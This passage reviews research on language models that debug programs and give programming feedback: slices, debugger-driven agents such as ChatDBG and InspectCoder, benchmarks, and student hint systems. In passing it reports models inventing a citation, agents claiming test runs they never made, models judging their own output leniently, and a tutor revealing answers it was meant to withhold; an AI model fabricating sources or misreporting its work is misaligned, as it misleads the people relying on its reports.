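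In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) found no such benefit from static slices when they tested GPT-5-mini on 500 bugs and feature requests from Python projects. Adding slices reduced the number of successful repairs in 8 of 12 settings, and the average change across all 12 was a loss of 3.5 repairs out of 500. But their prompts already contained the full text of the faulty files, so the slices only pointed to lines that were already there. Wu and colleagues used slices to supply code from outside the faulty function. Slices therefore seem most useful for repair when they add missing code, but neither study scored explanations.

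### Explanation scores and repairs

Porbeck and colleagues also added each explanation to a repair prompt and ran the failing test on the resulting fix. They then divided the attempts into quarters by explanation score. These are the shares of fixes that passed when the explanation came from a prompt with three modules or with everything:

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
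|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |

Problem identification, causal chain and actionability predicted successful repairs better than the other three criteria. For DeepSeek and Grok, fewer repairs succeeded with the worst explanations than with no explanation. False explanations could well cause this by directing the model to the wrong line.

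However, a hard bug tends to produce both a poor explanation and a failed fix, so the lowest quarter may consist mostly of explanations of hard bugs, while the figure without explanations covers all 12 bugs equally. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would help separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the bug's difficulty. The figures without explanations also come from only 36 attempts per model. The differences between the top and bottom quarters in the table are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats hundreds of attempts on the same 12 bugs as independent.

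The average benefit of an explanation varied between models. With explanations from pairs of modules, DeepSeek fixed 522 of 1,044 programs, the same 50% rate as without explanations, while gpt-5-mini improved from 30.6% to 47.2%. The researchers reran only the test that had originally failed, so a fix that passed could still have broken something else.

### A false explanation that scores well

The grounding criterion counts references to code without checking what the explanation says about them. Here is a fuller version of the earlier false explanation of `average_positive`:

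> When the loop reaches -2, L6 adds it to `total`. This makes the sum that L8 divides too small, so the result is below 5. The fix is to skip negative numbers before L6.

This explanation is short and readable, refers to real lines and recommends a specific change. Its steps follow from one another, so a judge could pass the causal chain. If it fails only on problem identification, it scores 5 out of 6. A correct explanation might say that the function divides by the length of the whole list instead of the number of positive elements. It would also score at most 5, because it loses the grounding point for not including a line number or function name.

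An automatic check that the cited lines and names exist would also accept the false explanation. The execution trace contradicts that explanation, but none of the six criteria involves comparing an explanation with a trace, so only the judge can reject it.

In the main experiment, the same model wrote the explanation, judged it, and wrote the fix. A model that misreads line 6 when explaining the bug may misread it again when judging the explanation.

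Models may also favour their own writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked 20 models to choose between answers of similar quality. DeepSeek-V3.2 consistently chose its own answer in 56.6% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 34.1% for pairs of other models' answers. The gap was similar on explanation tasks. Grok-4-Fast, a close relative of the Grok model that Porbeck and colleagues used, showed almost no bias, and nine of the 20 preferred other models' answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), in an overview of research, also describes self-preference as real but small and uneven.

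Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are factual. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether programs would pass particular unit tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but its chance of marking a failing program as passing was about 20 times as high when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. On a separate benchmark of instruction following, using a panel of different models reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and more reasoning did not help.

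Self-preference would probably raise a model's scores for every selection of evidence, so it does not easily explain why code and tests helped. But it makes comparisons between models unreliable, since DeepSeek's 4.53 and gpt-5-mini's 1.36 come from different judges. In the rating study, gpt-5-mini judged its own explanations more strictly than the other two models did, which is somewhat reassuring.

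Porbeck and colleagues ran inexpensive models at the lowest reasoning settings available. A model that reasons for longer might find the fault from the code and test alone, which would reduce the benefit of slices. The slices also list only the lines that ran, not the values that variables took, and the models had no way to look those values up. Those values would most directly refute the false explanation above.

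## Letting the model run the program and a debugger

A debugger can supply the variable values that slices leave out. It pauses a running program at a chosen line (a breakpoint) or at the point of a crash. A programmer can then print variables, move through the chain of function calls that led there, or execute one more line. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) lets a language model control ordinary debuggers, namely Pdb for Python, and LLDB and GDB for C and C++. The programmer types a question at the debugger's prompt, and the model can run debugger commands before it answers.

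### A session with ChatDBG

Levin and colleagues' main example comes from mistakes that students made in a data science course. A program loads a sample of 30 red and blue marbles and calls a library function, `bootstrap_statistic`, which draws new random samples of the same size and computes a statistic for each. The program asks for five samples, so the result, `stats`, should hold five numbers. An assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition is false) fails because it doesn't. The fault is in the function that should compute the proportion of blue marbles:

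```
def proportion_blue(sample):
    return sample
```

The session runs as follows:

1. The programmer prints `num_trials`, sees 5, and asks, "Why doesn't stats have 5 elements?"
2. ChatDBG sends the model this question, the error, the programmer's earlier command and its output, and an expanded stack trace. A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when the program stopped. ChatDBG adds the surrounding code and the variables' types and values to each call.
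3. The model prints the length of `stats`, which is 150.
4. It requests the documentation of `bootstrap_statistic` and learns that the function returns one statistic per sample.
5. It prints `proportion_blue`, which reveals only that this is a function, and then requests the source code.
6. It answers that `proportion_blue` returns the whole sample instead of one number, so each of the five trials adds an entire sample to `stats`. It suggests `return np.mean(sample == 'B')`.

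ChatDBG shows the programmer every command and its output, so most of the explanation is easy to check. Its last step is an inference, because the model never received the source code of `bootstrap_statistic` or printed the length of a sample. The inference is right, because five samples of 30 marbles make 150 elements.

With that bug fixed, a second assertion fails. It requires the mean of the five proportions to be close to 0.7, but the mean is 0.747. Once the programmer has confirmed that 0.7 is the true proportion, the model prints the five values, attributes the failure to the small number of trials and recommends 1,000 or more. Levin and colleagues present this as a success because the program contains nothing about the statistics involved. The diagnosis is sound, but the fix would almost never work. The assertion uses `np.isclose`, which by default allows a difference of only about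 0.000007 here, and the mean of 1,000 trials would typically miss 0.7 by about 0.002. Running the changed program once would probably have exposed the problem, but ChatDBG leaves testing fixes to the programmer.

ChatDBG also tells the model to treat a failed assertion as correct and look for the cause elsewhere. That is usually good advice, but it may be why the model did not question the tolerance.

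### Limits on commands and output

A debugger command can contain arbitrary code, including code that deletes files. For Python, ChatDBG therefore rejects any command from the model that calls a function outside an approved list, which the user can edit. For C and C++, it rejects any command that calls a function. Users can switch these filters off on an isolated machine.

To keep the output short, the expanded stack trace also leaves out calls inside libraries, shows only a few elements of each list and stops after three levels of nested data. The model can print omitted values when it needs them. This avoids some of the problems of pasting long traces into prompts, although the model has to identify which missing values matter.

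None of these measures prevents a false explanation. The only safeguard is that ChatDBG never edits the program, so a person has to accept the advice before it does any damage.

### How often ChatDBG was right

Levin and colleagues tested ChatDBG with a GPT-4 model on 22 bugs in unpublished student programs, with ten runs per bug. Using criteria set beforehand for each program, they counted an answer as a success only if it explained the error accurately and gave a usable fix. The success rate was 57% when the programmer asked only "why?" and 67% when the question described the expected result. It rose to 85% after a standard follow-up asking the model to continue its reasoning and provide a fix.

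Access to debugger commands nearly doubled the success rate compared with the expanded stack trace alone. However, the commands fetch source code as well as runtime values. Fourteen of the programs were notebooks, in which code is split into cells that the user runs separately. For these, the other commands rarely helped without one that returned a backward slice of the earlier cells. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from helping the model find the right code to read.

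The C and C++ tests used eight known bugs in real programs of 700 to 59,000 lines. Some of these bugs corrupt memory without an immediate crash, so the researchers compiled the programs with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. They left the sanitizer's report out of the initial prompt. The model's fix addressed the root cause in 36% of runs and only the immediate cause of the crash in another 55%. Four of the programs copy input into a buffer that is too small. The model tended to suggest a copy that stops at the end of the buffer, which prevents the crash but silently discards the rest of the input.

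Levin and colleagues write that ChatDBG correctly explained the crash in virtually all of these runs, but they scored the fixes and give no separate figure for how often the stated root cause was right.

### Models that struggled with debuggers

Early agents often benefited little from a debugger. In *debug-gym*, Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) gave agents up to 50 steps and ten edits to fix each of about 300 real issues in Python projects from the benchmark SWE-bench. All the agents could view files, edit them and run the tests. Some also had the Python debugger Pdb, either from the start or only after five edits. The table shows the share of issues fixed, averaged over three runs.

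| Model | No Pdb | Pdb from the start | Pdb after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

When given Pdb from the start, GPT-4o did slightly worse, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini gained 11 to 20 percentage points. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which may help them plan a debugging session.

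The size of the gains is harder to interpret. Without Pdb, both reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o, so the basic setup seems to have suited them badly. An agent without Pdb could also run code of its own choosing only by using one of its ten edits, so some of the gains may come from being able to run code at all.

Seeing real values does not guarantee a true explanation either. In one of Yuan and colleagues' smaller tests, a shopping cart should total 10.23, but Python rounds 10.225 to 10.22. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used Pdb to test how Python rounds this number, then wrote a working fix that rounds halves up. Its comment directly above the fix wrongly says that halves round "to nearest even", which would give 10.22.

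Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InspectCoder*, found that models have trouble with raw debuggers because they lose track of the session, for example by setting a breakpoint after the program has crashed, and because long debugger output confuses them. InspectCoder puts ordinary software between the model and Pdb to track the state of the session, block commands that are invalid in that state, shorten the output and let the model restart after a mistake.

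With this layer, Qwen2.5-Max fixed 67.9% of 607 faulty programs that it had written itself, compared with 25.7% with raw Pdb. (The paper's text gives the difference as 5.44%, but the figures in its table are consistent with one another.) When a language model made up the debugger's replies, the rate was 58.9%. Qwen2.5-Max therefore fixed more programs with a fake debugger that was easy to use than with raw Pdb, which is real but harder to use. Similarly, GPT-4 sometimes repaired more programs with imagined traces than with real ones.

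InspectCoder fixed 412 of the 607 programs, slightly more than the best competing method, which fixed 392 by logging the variables around each block of code and giving the log to the model.

InspectCoder also lets a model test an explanation before it proposes a fix. In one session, a program crashed while converting text to integers. The model paused the program and printed the variable `T1`, which held `(('1', '2', '3'),)`, a tuple inside another tuple. Its tentative explanation was that the program was trying to convert the whole inner tuple to an integer. To test this, it flattened `T1` in the paused program and resumed the run, which finished without an error. This is better evidence than the printed value alone, because removing the supposed cause also removed the error. Wang and colleagues did not score their system's explanations, so it is unclear how often such tests prevented a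 false one.

### Print statements that expose the cause

Programmers often print a few variables instead of using a debugger. *DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) automates this habit. Its motivating example is a Java function that turns a number into a shade of grey. The function forces the input, `value`, into the permitted range and stores the result in `v`. It then mistakenly computes the shade, `g`, from `value` instead of `v`, so an out-of-range input produces an invalid colour and crashes the program.

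The error message suggests an obvious but wrong repair, which is to force `g` into range as well. Three printed values point to the real fault:

| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| `value` | -0.5 |
| `v` | 0.0 |
| `g` | -127 |

Since `v` is already valid, a `g` computed from it would be valid too. The value -127 must come from the unrestricted input.

In DebugRepair, a model chooses the variables and inserts the print statements. The model could accidentally change the program while doing this, so ordinary software removes all print statements and comments from the new version, checks that the rest matches the original line by line, and checks that the new version compiles. If the model fails these checks ten times, a fixed set of rules inserts the print statements instead. A print statement that itself changes something, for example by taking the next item from an iterator, would still pass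 the line-by-line comparison.

With GPT-3.5 and a limit of 32 candidate fixes per bug, DebugRepair correctly fixed 224 of the Defects4J bugs, while a basic prompt fixed 142. DebugRepair also shortens the failing test and shows the model its earlier failed attempts, so the printed values explain only part of the difference. The researchers told the model where the fault was, which removes much of the work of debugging.

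### Finding 610 planted faults

The models in these experiments are now old. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in October 2026 with two OpenAI models, Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and the open model Qwen 3.8.

They started with correct Python solutions to problems from the programming site LeetCode and planted 610 faults, each a change to one expression on one line. One function, for example, finds the largest profit from buying a share and selling it later. It should subtract the lowest earlier price from the current price (`v - mi`), but the planted fault adds the two (`v + mi`). Other faults shift a number by one, alter a condition, substitute a wrong variable or return a constant.

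The models may have seen the original solutions in training. Daxerer and colleagues therefore rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that preserve its behaviour:

- renaming the variables
- disguising constants and splitting expressions into several steps
- restructuring loops and adding double negations to conditions
- adding irrelevant code and misleading comments
- combining many of these changes

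They kept a rewritten program only if its correct version passed all the tests, its faulty version failed at the same assertion as before, and undoing the planted change repaired the faulty version. This left 3,022 rewritten programs.

The models received the problem description and the faulty program, but not the tests, and had to name the faulty line. In the first setting, they had no tools. In the second, they could run scripts and use a debugger if they chose. The third added an instruction to use these tools and gather runtime evidence before deciding. Running every combination twice gave 65,376 runs. The table shows how often each model named a line of the faulty statement.

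| Model | Programs | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | Original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Luna 6 | Rewritten | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | Original | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | Rewritten | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | Original | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Sol 6.1 | Rewritten | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Encouraging tool use removed 63% of Luna 6's errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's on the rewritten programs. On the original programs, it removed 41% of Luna 6's errors and 27% of Qwen 3.8's, though Qwen 3.8's small gain there could be due to chance. Sol 6.1 already made almost no errors.

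In about 70% of the errors that the two hardest kinds of rewriting caused, the model misidentified a condition that now contained a double negation as the bug. The mistake is understandable because the model is told that the program contains one injected bug, and a double negation looks like one. Running the program shows that the condition still gives the right result.

On rewritten programs, encouraging the models to use tools multiplied the number of tokens by 14.7 to 27.0, the time by 5.3 to 7.7 and the price by 3.4 to 5.0. Sol 6.1 without tools was more accurate than either Luna 6 or Qwen 3.8 with them. It took about 5 seconds per program, compared with 47 for Luna 6 and 350 for Qwen 3.8 when they were encouraged to use tools.

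When the tools were optional, the models used the debugger in at most 0.9% of runs on original programs and in 0.2–6.2% of runs on rewritten ones. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran a short script instead, while Luna 6 used no tool in 88% of runs on rewritten programs. Even so, offering the tools as an option gave Luna 6 most of the benefit of encouraging their use, and gave Qwen 3.8 nearly all of it.

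Some of that benefit may not come from runtime evidence. In a rough breakdown by Daxerer and colleagues, almost half of Luna 6's gain from optional tools came from runs in which it called none.

### What a correct line number leaves open

These programs are unusually easy to debug by reading. The typical faulty program has 12 to 14 lines, a complete description of what it should do and exactly one fault. A reader who knows that profit is the selling price minus the buying price can spot the error in `v + mi` without running the program. Rewriting the code does not disguise the task, because the problem description stays the same. The five types of fault also do not include the bug in `average_positive`, which is a correct line in the wrong block.

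The score also depends only on the line the model named, although the model had to give an explanation too. Daxerer and colleagues checked 195 of these explanations with the help of a language model, and one of the researchers verified the results. The explanation identified the planted fault in 192 cases, but all 195 came from runs that had already named an accepted line. An explanation could also pass this check and still contain a false statement, for example about how often a loop runs.

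The study therefore shows that strong models rarely need to run a short program to find a simple fault in it. It does not show whether their other statements about the program's behaviour are true. Readers can check those statements against values recorded during a run, even if the model didn't need the values to find the fault. The values have to come from the tool's own output, because agents sometimes report runs that they never made.

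The models could also have made better use of their runs. Depending on the model, only 1–26% of their scripts compared the program's result with an expected one. The rest printed output for the model to interpret, although every problem description included examples with the correct answers.

### Larger programs

The best comparison on full-sized projects finds no advantage for debuggers over other ways of running code. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, tested two open models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. One agent could run any command in a shell, including scripts and code with added print statements. The other had Pdb and a restricted way to run Python. In early trials, the Pdb agent kept editing files without looking at the program's state, so the researchers blocked its edits until it used the debugger successfully.

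| Model | Shell, one run | Pdb, one run | Two shell runs | One shell run and one Pdb run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% |

The last two columns give the chance that at least one of two runs solves an issue. For a mixed pair, Magnuson and colleagues estimate it from three runs of each agent. If the shell agent solved an issue in s of its three runs and the Pdb agent in p of its three, the estimate is

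1 − (3 − s)(3 − p) / 9.

The fraction is the share of the nine possible pairs of runs in which both runs fail. With one run each, the Pdb agent seemed to solve some issues that the shell agent could not, but most of this difference disappeared over repeated runs. InspectCoder reports fixing 33 bugs that none of four competitors fixed, but the same problem weakens this result because it rests on one run per system.

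Adding a debugger to the shell agent did not improve its results. Both models may have been trained more on using shells than debuggers. Because both agents could run code, the comparison does not show whether an agent needs runtime evidence.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) gives some evidence that gathering runtime information more deliberately helps on harder problems. It adds a separate step that diagnoses the bug by running tests that reproduce it, before another agent writes the fix. It solved 2.0 and 3.9 percentage points more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified than two standard agents did, and 8.0 to 8.9 points more in the harder SWE-bench Pro. It also cost nearly twice as much per issue on the easier set, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the diagnosis.

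Some bugs are hard to find without running the software. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects bugs that appear only after several user actions in an interactive program. An agent receives the code and a vague request, such as to find and fix problems in a project management tool's sharing feature, and has to work out what to test. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of the tasks.

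Models are also far from perfect at diagnosing failures in large systems. In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of 120 real failures in distributed systems, which run across many computers, and asked which blocks of code had caused them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 72.6% of the blocks. Seventy-five of the reports had no usable stack trace from the system's own code.

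The agents typically erred by accepting a plausible explanation near the symptom and looking no further. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that had missed every faulty block. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, while the other four described the failure correctly but blamed a different place in the code. In a small trial on six bugs, the researchers also gave diagnoses to a repair agent. The agent edited the faulty block in 50.0% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11.1% with no diagnosis and 0% with a poor one.

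## Hints for student programmers

A professional who doubts an explanation of a bug can check it by setting a breakpoint, but a beginner may not know how to use a debugger or see any reason to doubt the explanation. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) found that students in a first programming course struggle to spot errors in code written by a model.

In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) tested whether students can spot false feedback. They gave 11 first-year students four exam answers, each with feedback from GPT-4 Turbo, and asked whether the feedback identified real errors. Some students did not return all four questionnaires.

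| Program | Feedback | Students who believed it | Their average rating of its usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 1, faulty | True | 11 of 11 | 4.4 |
| Exercise 1, faulty | False | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Exercise 2, faulty | True but incomplete | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Exercise 2, correct | False | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

Six of ten students believed feedback that described invented problems in a correct program, while five of ten believed true feedback on the same exercise. The samples are small, but these students showed no sign of being able to tell true feedback from false. Many of those who judged correctly had run the code. Some students found false feedback "perfect", and others distrusted the feedback because it was confusing or contained no code.

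### What false feedback does to learners

According to research cited in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), feedback is particularly harmful when it tells students that a wrong answer is right, because they find that error harder to detect. In programming courses, tests can prevent many such errors, but they don't remove the danger of convincing wrong explanations. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines feedback on statistics exams, describes how such explanations can teach students a false concept without their noticing, whereas obvious errors mainly frustrate or distract them.

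Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, studied model-written feedback to 215 students in a Python course. When a submission failed, the student received a short written hint, a test case meant to expose the error, or only the usual test verdicts. GPT-4o mini wrote the hints and test cases from the exercise and the student's code, without running any code.

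Only 66% of the test cases were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and a reference solution passed. Both programs failed another 24%, so a student who trusted one of these would have been trying to produce a wrong result. The remaining 10% exposed no error. Students who received invalid test cases did substantially worse, although this may be partly because the model writes more invalid test cases for programs that are already worse.

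Heickal and Lan suggest training a model to predict which test cases are invalid. If an exercise has a reference solution, ordinary software can instead run each test case on the student's program and the reference solution, and discard it unless the student's program fails and the reference solution passes.

The odds of eventually solving the exercise were about 2.3 times as high for students who received hints in words as for students who received only verdicts. GPT-4.1 judged 2.0% of 442 hints incorrect, but no person checked its judgments, and hints can't be tested by running them against a reference solution.

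A model is also more likely to lack relevant facts when a course teaches recent technology. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026), students in a web development course solved exercises faster with GPT-4o's feedback than without it. But the researchers conclude that the feedback was worse for technologies released after the model's training data ended.

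### A debugging assistant in the programming environment

*Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance* (Artser, Karol and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that shows students where to look for evidence. The assistant is part of a JetBrains plugin for taking courses inside a professional programming environment, and it supports Kotlin. When a student's program fails a test, the assistant offers a debugging session with breakpoints already set in the code. Hovering over a breakpoint shows a hint about that line.

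The assistant needs a corrected version of the program before it can choose the breakpoints. It either gets one from a database of earlier solutions or has a model write one.

| Step | What does the work |
|---|---|
| Find a failing test | The test runner |
| Look for a similar solution that passes this test | A similarity score from a trained network, with a cutoff of 0.8 |
| If there is none, write five possible fixes | GPT-4o |
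| Decide which fixes would pass the failing test | o3-mini, without running the test |
| Pick the fix closest to the student's code | Similarity scores |
| Mark the lines that the fix changes | A comparison of the two programs |
| Find other lines worth inspecting | Slicing and three fixed rules |
| Write a hint for each breakpoint | GPT-4o |

The three rules encode habits of experienced programmers:

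- If the fix changes a condition, stop at the start of each block that depends on it.
- If the fix changes a line that modifies a variable, stop before and after the modification.
- If the fix is inside a function, stop at the start of the function and wherever the program calls it.

Slicing alone would select too many lines, so the assistant keeps only those that the rules also select. In `average_positive`, the right fix moves line 7 under the `if`, so the assistant would mark line 7. Whether or not the hint is correct, a student who pauses there on the second pass can see `count` rise from 1 to 2 while `x` is -2.

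The comparison, the slicing and the rules are deterministic, but they all start from the fix, so if the fix is wrong, they will select breakpoints for the wrong bug. This makes the use of o3-mini the weakest decision in the design. The plugin already runs tests on the student's computer, but Artser and colleagues have o3-mini predict the result to save time. They run the real tests later, to decide which fixes to add to the database.

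They checked these predictions on fixes for 1,796 incorrect submissions. The precision was 0.70, so 30% of the fixes that o3-mini predicted would pass failed. The recall was 0.87, so it identified 87% of the working fixes. A prediction took 6.5 seconds on average, but the paper gives no time for running the test, so it is hard to judge how much time prediction saves in exchange for these errors.

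The breakpoints did better in a separate evaluation. Two of the researchers marked suitable breakpoints for 32 pairs of faulty and fixed programs. The assistant found 70% of these breakpoints, and 90% of the ones it chose matched theirs. But this evaluation assumed that the fix was correct. Together, the two results suggest that students would see worse breakpoints than the 90% implies, at least when the fix does not come from the database.

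In the usability study, eight students tried a clickable prototype in 15-minute interviews. Most found it intuitive, but five said that generic hints such as "Check if this value is correct" were not enough. The final version therefore gives more detail, but a detailed explanation is more likely to be false than a request to check a value.

In the classroom pilot, 20 students had 90 minutes for several programming exercises and two debugging tasks. Only eight used the assistant. Artser and colleagues think the others knew too little Kotlin and spent the session on syntax errors. The eight rated the breakpoint locations 3.13 out of 5 for correctness and the explanations 3.25 for clarity. The pilot did not measure learning, and none of the three evaluations checked whether the hints were true.

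### Static checks on the next step

The assistant grew out of an earlier JetBrains system, which Birillo, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) describe in *One Step at a Time*. That system tells a student what to do next, whether or not the program has failed a test. GPT-4 breaks the exercise into small goals, writes code for the next one and describes that code in a sentence. The student sees the sentence first and can then ask for the code.

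Static analysis edits the code before the description is written:

- It removes changes to functions that the student has already finished, and keeps changes to only one function.
- It replaces a function of up to three lines with the course author's own version.
- It applies automatic corrections from 30 style and quality checks. One of them turns `month >= 1 && month <= 12` into the range `1..12`.
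- It cuts the change down to one step. If the model has written a whole new function, for example, the student gets only its first line and a placeholder for the rest.

Two experts rated the hints from the cheaper GPT-3.5 in two rounds. In the first round, only 27% of 24 hints were free of misleading information, such as a call to the wrong function. Birillo and colleagues then added several of the static checks and changed the prompts. In the second round, which used 48 different programs, the share of hints that gave a suitable next step rose from 41% to 54%, but the share free of misleading information rose only slightly.

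This is to be expected, since the checks control the amount and quality of the code the student sees but don't test whether the hint is true. Birillo and colleagues may have done more for truthfulness by deleting the word "explain" from the prompt and asking for a short instruction instead. An instruction to add a loop, for example, contains fewer claims about the student's program than an explanation does.

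Fourteen students later used the GPT-4 version and requested 191 hints. They opened the code for 101 of the hints and accepted it 65 times. One student finished a whole project using only hints. Eleven of the 14 said they tried to solve the exercise themselves when a hint was unclear. Birillo and colleagues think this suggests that many students would stop trusting an inaccurate system.

Analysers can also supply facts for the explanation itself. *An integrated LLM, static analysis, and retrieval pipeline for concept-linked feedback* describes a system that gives a model both an analyser's findings and passages from the course materials. On 200 student submissions in C#, the analyser's findings reduced unsupported claims, but only 89% of the system's own findings were technically accurate.

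### Running the fix, and trying out the explanation

*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system, GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val, that avoids the assistant's main weakness by running the tests. The system runs the student's program to find a failing test, asks GPT-4 for ten fixes, keeps those that pass every test and picks the one closest to the student's code. Given the failing test and that fix, GPT-4 then writes a detailed explanation and a one-sentence hint.

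Before the student sees the hint, GPT-3.5 plays a weaker student. It tries to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of successful repairs, the system accepts the hint when

n₂ ≥ n₁ and (n₂ ≥ 5 or n₂ ≥ n₁ + 2.5).

For example, if there is one success without the explanation, there must be at least four with it for the hint to be accepted. After three rejected hints, the system stops and leaves the student to a human tutor.

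Two experienced tutors rated the hints for 79 faulty programs. The table shows how many of the delivered hints were correct, informative and easy to understand without revealing too much.

| Source of the hint | Basic algorithms | Text patterns | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 with failing test | 72.0% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 with failing test and fix | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
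| Full system | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The full system withheld its hint for 12.5–26.7% of the programs, while the other methods always gave one. The test and the fix therefore seem to help GPT-4 write better hints, though each column covers only 24 to 30 programs.

As in the NExT study, a successful repair shows that an explanation is useful but doesn't establish that it is true. A capable model can repair a program despite a bad explanation. When GPT-4 served as the simulated student instead of GPT-3.5, the share of good hints for basic algorithms fell from 94.7% to 84.8%. GPT-3.5 is now far behind current models, so anyone rebuilding this system would have to find a suitably weak student model again.

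### Hints that instructors write

*An Explainable AI Assistant for Introductory Programming Education* (Hoq, Pitts and colleagues, 2026) describes Insight, a system that prevents the language model from writing hints for students. Instead, an instructor writes examples of faulty solutions, marks the errors and writes feedback for each error. A parser turns a student's program into a syntax tree, and a trained network picks out the parts most associated with failure. The student receives the feedback for the most similar marked error if the similarity is above 50%.

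Feedback that an instructor wrote for an example program can be wrong for a student's program. On one exercise, Insight gave the right feedback for 63% of the errors, the wrong feedback for 23%, and none for 14%. Hoq and colleagues then had GPT-4o reject feedback that did not fit, which cut the wrong feedback to 1.2% but would leave more than a third of the errors without automatic feedback. Most of the mismatches came from programs that differed greatly from the instructor's examples, so the system works best for mistakes that the instructor has anticipated.

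Students were lukewarm. In a survey of 69, 45.5% agreed that the suggestions were useful and 34.8% that they were specific enough to help.

### Keeping hints true and keeping solutions back

A tutor should avoid false statements and should usually avoid giving away the solution. Designers often call protections for both aims "guardrails", but a hint can meet one aim and fail the other.

The tutor in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) has separate mechanisms for checking correctness and withholding solutions. The system can compile the student's code and run it against tests. The model describes the results but does not determine whether the code is right. Ordinary code limits how much help each reply can give, from encouragement alone to a complete program. Another program removes solution code, and a second model checks risky replies.

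During testing, the tutor in effect told a student to use "less than" instead of "less than or equal" in a comparison. The hint was correct, but the checking model rejected it for giving away the answer. By contrast, the question "What happens to `total` when the loop adds -2?" doesn't reveal the answer or contain code, but it wrongly implies that `average_positive` adds -2.

A badly worded grounding instruction caused false statements. Pisan had told the model to base every claim about the course on retrieved course material. When the search found nothing relevant, the model invented a citation. The corrected instruction lets the model cite only sources that the search returned, and a program could also check that each cited source was among them.

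By the final test, the tutor stayed within its limits in every scripted conversation. But each test had only about two dozen turns and involved no real students. The tests measured whether the tutor withheld solutions, not how often the model explained a test result incorrectly.

Withholding solutions matters for learning. Pisan cites a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which school students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot guided them with questions did not do worse in the exam.

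More recent evidence from programming is less clear. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback from three models, including GPT-5.5, in a web development course. Students who had received feedback earlier in a part of the course were less likely to solve that part's final-project exercises. But only incorrect submissions triggered feedback, so students who struggled may simply have received more of it.

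A ban on answers is also hard to enforce. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three tutors with 131 adults. One tutor was supposed only to ask questions, but it gave the full answer in about one session in six. Another, which gradually offered more help to stuck learners, gave the full answer in one session in sixteen and frustrated them less.

### False hints that pass the checks

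A fix can pass a test for the wrong reason. Suppose a model changes line 8 of `average_positive` to `return total / (count - 1)`. On `[4, -2, 6]`, this returns 10 / 2, the expected 5. A tool that compares the two programs would mark line 8, and the student might get a hint that `count` always ends up one too high. But on `[4, 6]`, `count` is correct, and the new version returns 10 instead of 5.

A larger set of tests would reject this fix, but even when a fix is good, the explanation that comes with it can be wrong. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's corrected programs with its feedback. When the corrected program passed the tests, the feedback identified a real error in only 36–73% of cases, depending on the exercise.

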